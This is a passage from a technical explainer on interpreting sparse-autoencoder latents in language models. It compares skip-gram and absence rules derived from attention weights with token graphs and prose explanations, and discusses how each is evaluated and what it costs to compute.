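| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is barely below zero, so it can't directly cancel much of the activation. Its main effect must be to draw attention away from "://". Here is how that works with invented numbers, where the second column is $e^{s}$, a token's attention before the head divides it by the total:

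| Token | Attention before division | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 4 | 1.0 |
| twitter | 8 | −0.1 |
| any other | 1 | 0 |

Suppose "http://cnn.com" has five tokens: "http", "://", "cnn", "." and "com". The attention adds up to 8, and the activation is

$$\frac{4 \times 1.0}{8} = 0.50$$

Replacing "cnn" with "twitter" raises the total to 15 and gives

$$\frac{4 \times 1.0 - 8 \times 0.1}{15} \approx 0.21$$

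Even if "twitter" had a value score of zero, the activation would fall to 4/15, or 0.27, so most of the drop comes from lost attention.

### Counting rules

Because a head averages over many tokens, its output can also depend on how often a word appears. Suppose each copy of "games" has an attention of 1 and a value score of 1, and the marker at the start of the text has an attention of 4 and a value score of 0. Ignoring all other tokens, $n$ copies give an activation of

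$$\frac{n}{n+4}$$

which is 0.20 for one copy, 0.33 for two and 0.43 for three. If the autoencoder subtracts a constant of 0.3 before setting negative values to zero, the latent is active only from the second copy on.

A counting rule can also compare how often two tokens occur. If an opening bracket has a value score of 1, a closing bracket has −1, and both receive equal attention, the sum is positive only while some bracket is still open. Earlier theoretical work showed that an attention head can match brackets this way.

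Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few counting rules. One first-layer latent is active on "games", and its activation in their examples rises with the number of times the word appears:

| Occurrences of "games" | Activation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.51 |

These are different texts, all chosen for their high activations, so something else could explain the order. Adding copies of "games" to one text, while keeping its length the same, would be a better test.

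### How well skip-gram rules predict

The input autoencoder has 24,576 latents, so there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output latent. Friedman and colleagues narrowed the pairs down by taking the 100 input latents with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 latents with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first uses only the weights and multiplies the two scores. The second uses some training texts to estimate how much the output latent's activation would change if the pair's contribution to attention changed slightly. With few rules, the second ranking gave higher recall but lower precision.

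To test the rules, they trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 latents per head. For each latent, they took the 100 text openings with the strongest activations out of 50,000 sequences, and 100 random ones with an activation of zero. Half of these served for training and half for testing. (The appendix describes 150 of each, split three ways. Either way, about 50 active and 50 inactive openings remain for the test.)

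Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the latents well. Latents in later layers scored lower and needed more rules, and N2G's graphs also do worse in later layers. The researchers suggest that the input latents may not be the right building blocks in those layers.

High scores are easier to reach on the balanced test than on ordinary text. Even a rule that always predicts activity would have an F1 of 0.67. Suppose a list of 100 rules has perfect recall, and each rule wrongly matches one inactive token in 1,000, with no overlap. The list's precision would be 0.91 in this test, but only about 0.01 on text where the latent is active on one token in 1,000. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision. They also set precision to 1 when the rules predict no activity, which can raise the average precision for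 short lists.

Rules derived from weights can include irrelevant cases. For example, the rules listed for the "If … then" latent include some that pair "Both" with input latents labelled "pos69" and "pos81". These labels seem to refer to text positions past the end of the experiment's sequences, which were only 64 tokens long.

### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each latent's highest-scoring skip-gram rule and searched for a distractor. This is an input latent that attracts more attention than the rule's first token and has a negative value score. They give several figures for how common distractors are, which count different things:

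| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over a fourth | first-layer latents with an absence rule |
| over a third | first-layer latents with a skip-gram rule and at least one distractor |
| a majority | latents with a skip-gram rule and a distractor, across all layers |
| 5–25% | texts matching a skip-gram rule that also contain its distractor |

The first two figures, from the abstract and the introduction, seem to describe nearly the same thing. Both could be right if the first is a share of all latents and the second a share of those with a skip-gram rule. The "majority" is compatible with both because absence rules become more common in later layers. The last figure doesn't conflict with the others because it is a share of texts.

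The criterion is also easy to satisfy. With 24,576 candidates, a latent could have a distractor by chance, and that distractor might rarely appear in the same text as the rule. Friedman and colleagues call their estimate rough, but they found that activations were lower on average in texts that contained the distractor. For first-layer latents, they also added copies of the distracting word to the start of matching texts, and the average activation fell with each copy.

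However, the average stayed well above zero. A distractor that only weakens the latent's activation would not change the result of a test that counts any positive activation as a firing. The test also needs a control with neutral words, because any added word takes some attention away from the others.

### Why activating texts don't reveal absence rules

Someone who reads the top texts of the "://" and "com" latent will see many web addresses, none of them from Twitter. But those texts also lack thousands of other words, and nothing marks "twitter" as the important one. Its absence might not even be noticeable. If 5% of all matching texts contain the distractor, the chance that 20 random ones don't is

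$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

N2G has the same problem because it can only mask tokens that are in the text. In "http://cnn.com", masking "cnn" barely changes the activation, so N2G replaces "cnn" with a wildcard without ever trying "twitter" in its place. The finished pattern also matches "http://twitter.com".

Texts that match the pattern but don't activate the neuron would expose the mistake. An evaluator could run the graph over ordinary text, collect its false alarms, and look for words that are more common in them than in the correct matches. This requires no autoencoders, but it finds only fairly common distractors, whereas the weights can reveal a rare one.

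The weight-based method applies only to the outputs of attention heads, so it can't explain an MLP neuron or a latent of the residual stream. Beyond the first layer, its rules refer to input latents instead of words, and those latents also need explaining. Translating the latents back into tokens layer by layer makes the rules longer and longer, and the translation is incomplete because it ignores the MLP layers.

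The method also assumes that a single input latent both attracts the attention and raises the output latent. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an output latent that activates when the previous word is an adjective. Position determines where the head attends, and the word's meaning determines the effect, so no single input latent scores high on both. The rules also treat each pair separately. "If" might attract attention from "then" except when "If" is very far back, and the "If … then" rule can't express that exception.

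### Choosing between the formats

Prose can describe more kinds of pattern than either token graphs or skip-gram rules, but it is harder to check.

| | Token graph | Skip-gram and absence rules | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | activating texts and repeated runs of the model | autoencoders for the input and output of the attention step | activating texts and a capable language model |
| Predicts by | matching tokens | matching tokens in the first layer, input latents in later ones | a language model's judgement |
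| Distance between words | fixed | any | any |
| Several required context words | yes | no | yes |
| Words that must be absent | no | yes | yes, if the writer knows about them |
| Categories and topics | one token at a time | through input latents | yes |

N2G takes the least compute to set up for a new model. Friedman's method needs an autoencoder for every head it explains, and each one in the study was trained on 2 billion tokens. Once these are trained, scoring the pairs takes only matrix multiplication, and the weight-based ranking needs no texts. In later layers, however, predicting activity on a new text requires running the model to find which input latents are active, while a token graph needs only the text.

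Prose explanations take more compute because a language model has to write each one and then apply it. They are also less repeatable. Feldhus and Kopf report that they are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of language model, and are often too broad or generic.

Zhang and colleagues looked at latents that cover nearly all the tokens starting with one letter, plus many others. A test can hide that breadth if it uses equal numbers of tokens from each group. On such a sample, the description "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78, but on the whole vocabulary, none of the five descriptions they tried scored above 0.65, including the rules written by Claude. They recommend scoring explanations on the whole vocabulary, which is feasible when the input is a single token. For longer texts, token graphs have the advantage because they take little compute to check.

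Deliberate counterexamples can also reveal explanations that are too broad. Ma and colleagues used them to test 248 of the latents that hadn't responded clearly to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. Text with the proposed pattern but no reasoning succeeded if it raised the latent to at least half of its maximum activation. A paraphrase of a reasoning passage succeeded if the activation stayed below 5% of the maximum. By these tests, none of the 248 latents was a detector of reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

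The procedure took about two hours for up to 20 latents on one A100 graphics card, or roughly six minutes each. That is too slow for every latent in a large autoencoder but practical for a few important ones. The same procedure would also work on token graphs. A language model could write sentences that match a stored pattern but use it in an unusual way, and the real latent's activations on those sentences would show whether the pattern is too loose.

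*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a format between token patterns and prose. It describes latents in a small formal language whose basic elements match anything from exact wording to broader concepts, with modifiers that narrow or widen the match. A description could express "a number followed by a unit of weight" without listing every number, as a trie must, and would be less vague than a free sentence. The language was developed by repeatedly examining a sample of real latents until it could describe them all. Deciding whether a word belongs to a concept still takes judgement, so matching text to these descriptions is less mechanical than matching it to a token graph.

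None of the token-based formats suits a latent that responds to meaning across different wordings. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens, and the share of latents that passed as concepts doubled to 34.8%. They also tested how well single latents detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, the best span-level latent still detected 66% of the passages, while the best latents from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. The test was especially hard for the token-level latents because the rewritten passages left out the words that had activated them. But "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" may share no important words with a passage about changing a recipe. A graph would then need a separate pattern for each, while one sentence of prose could cover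 both.
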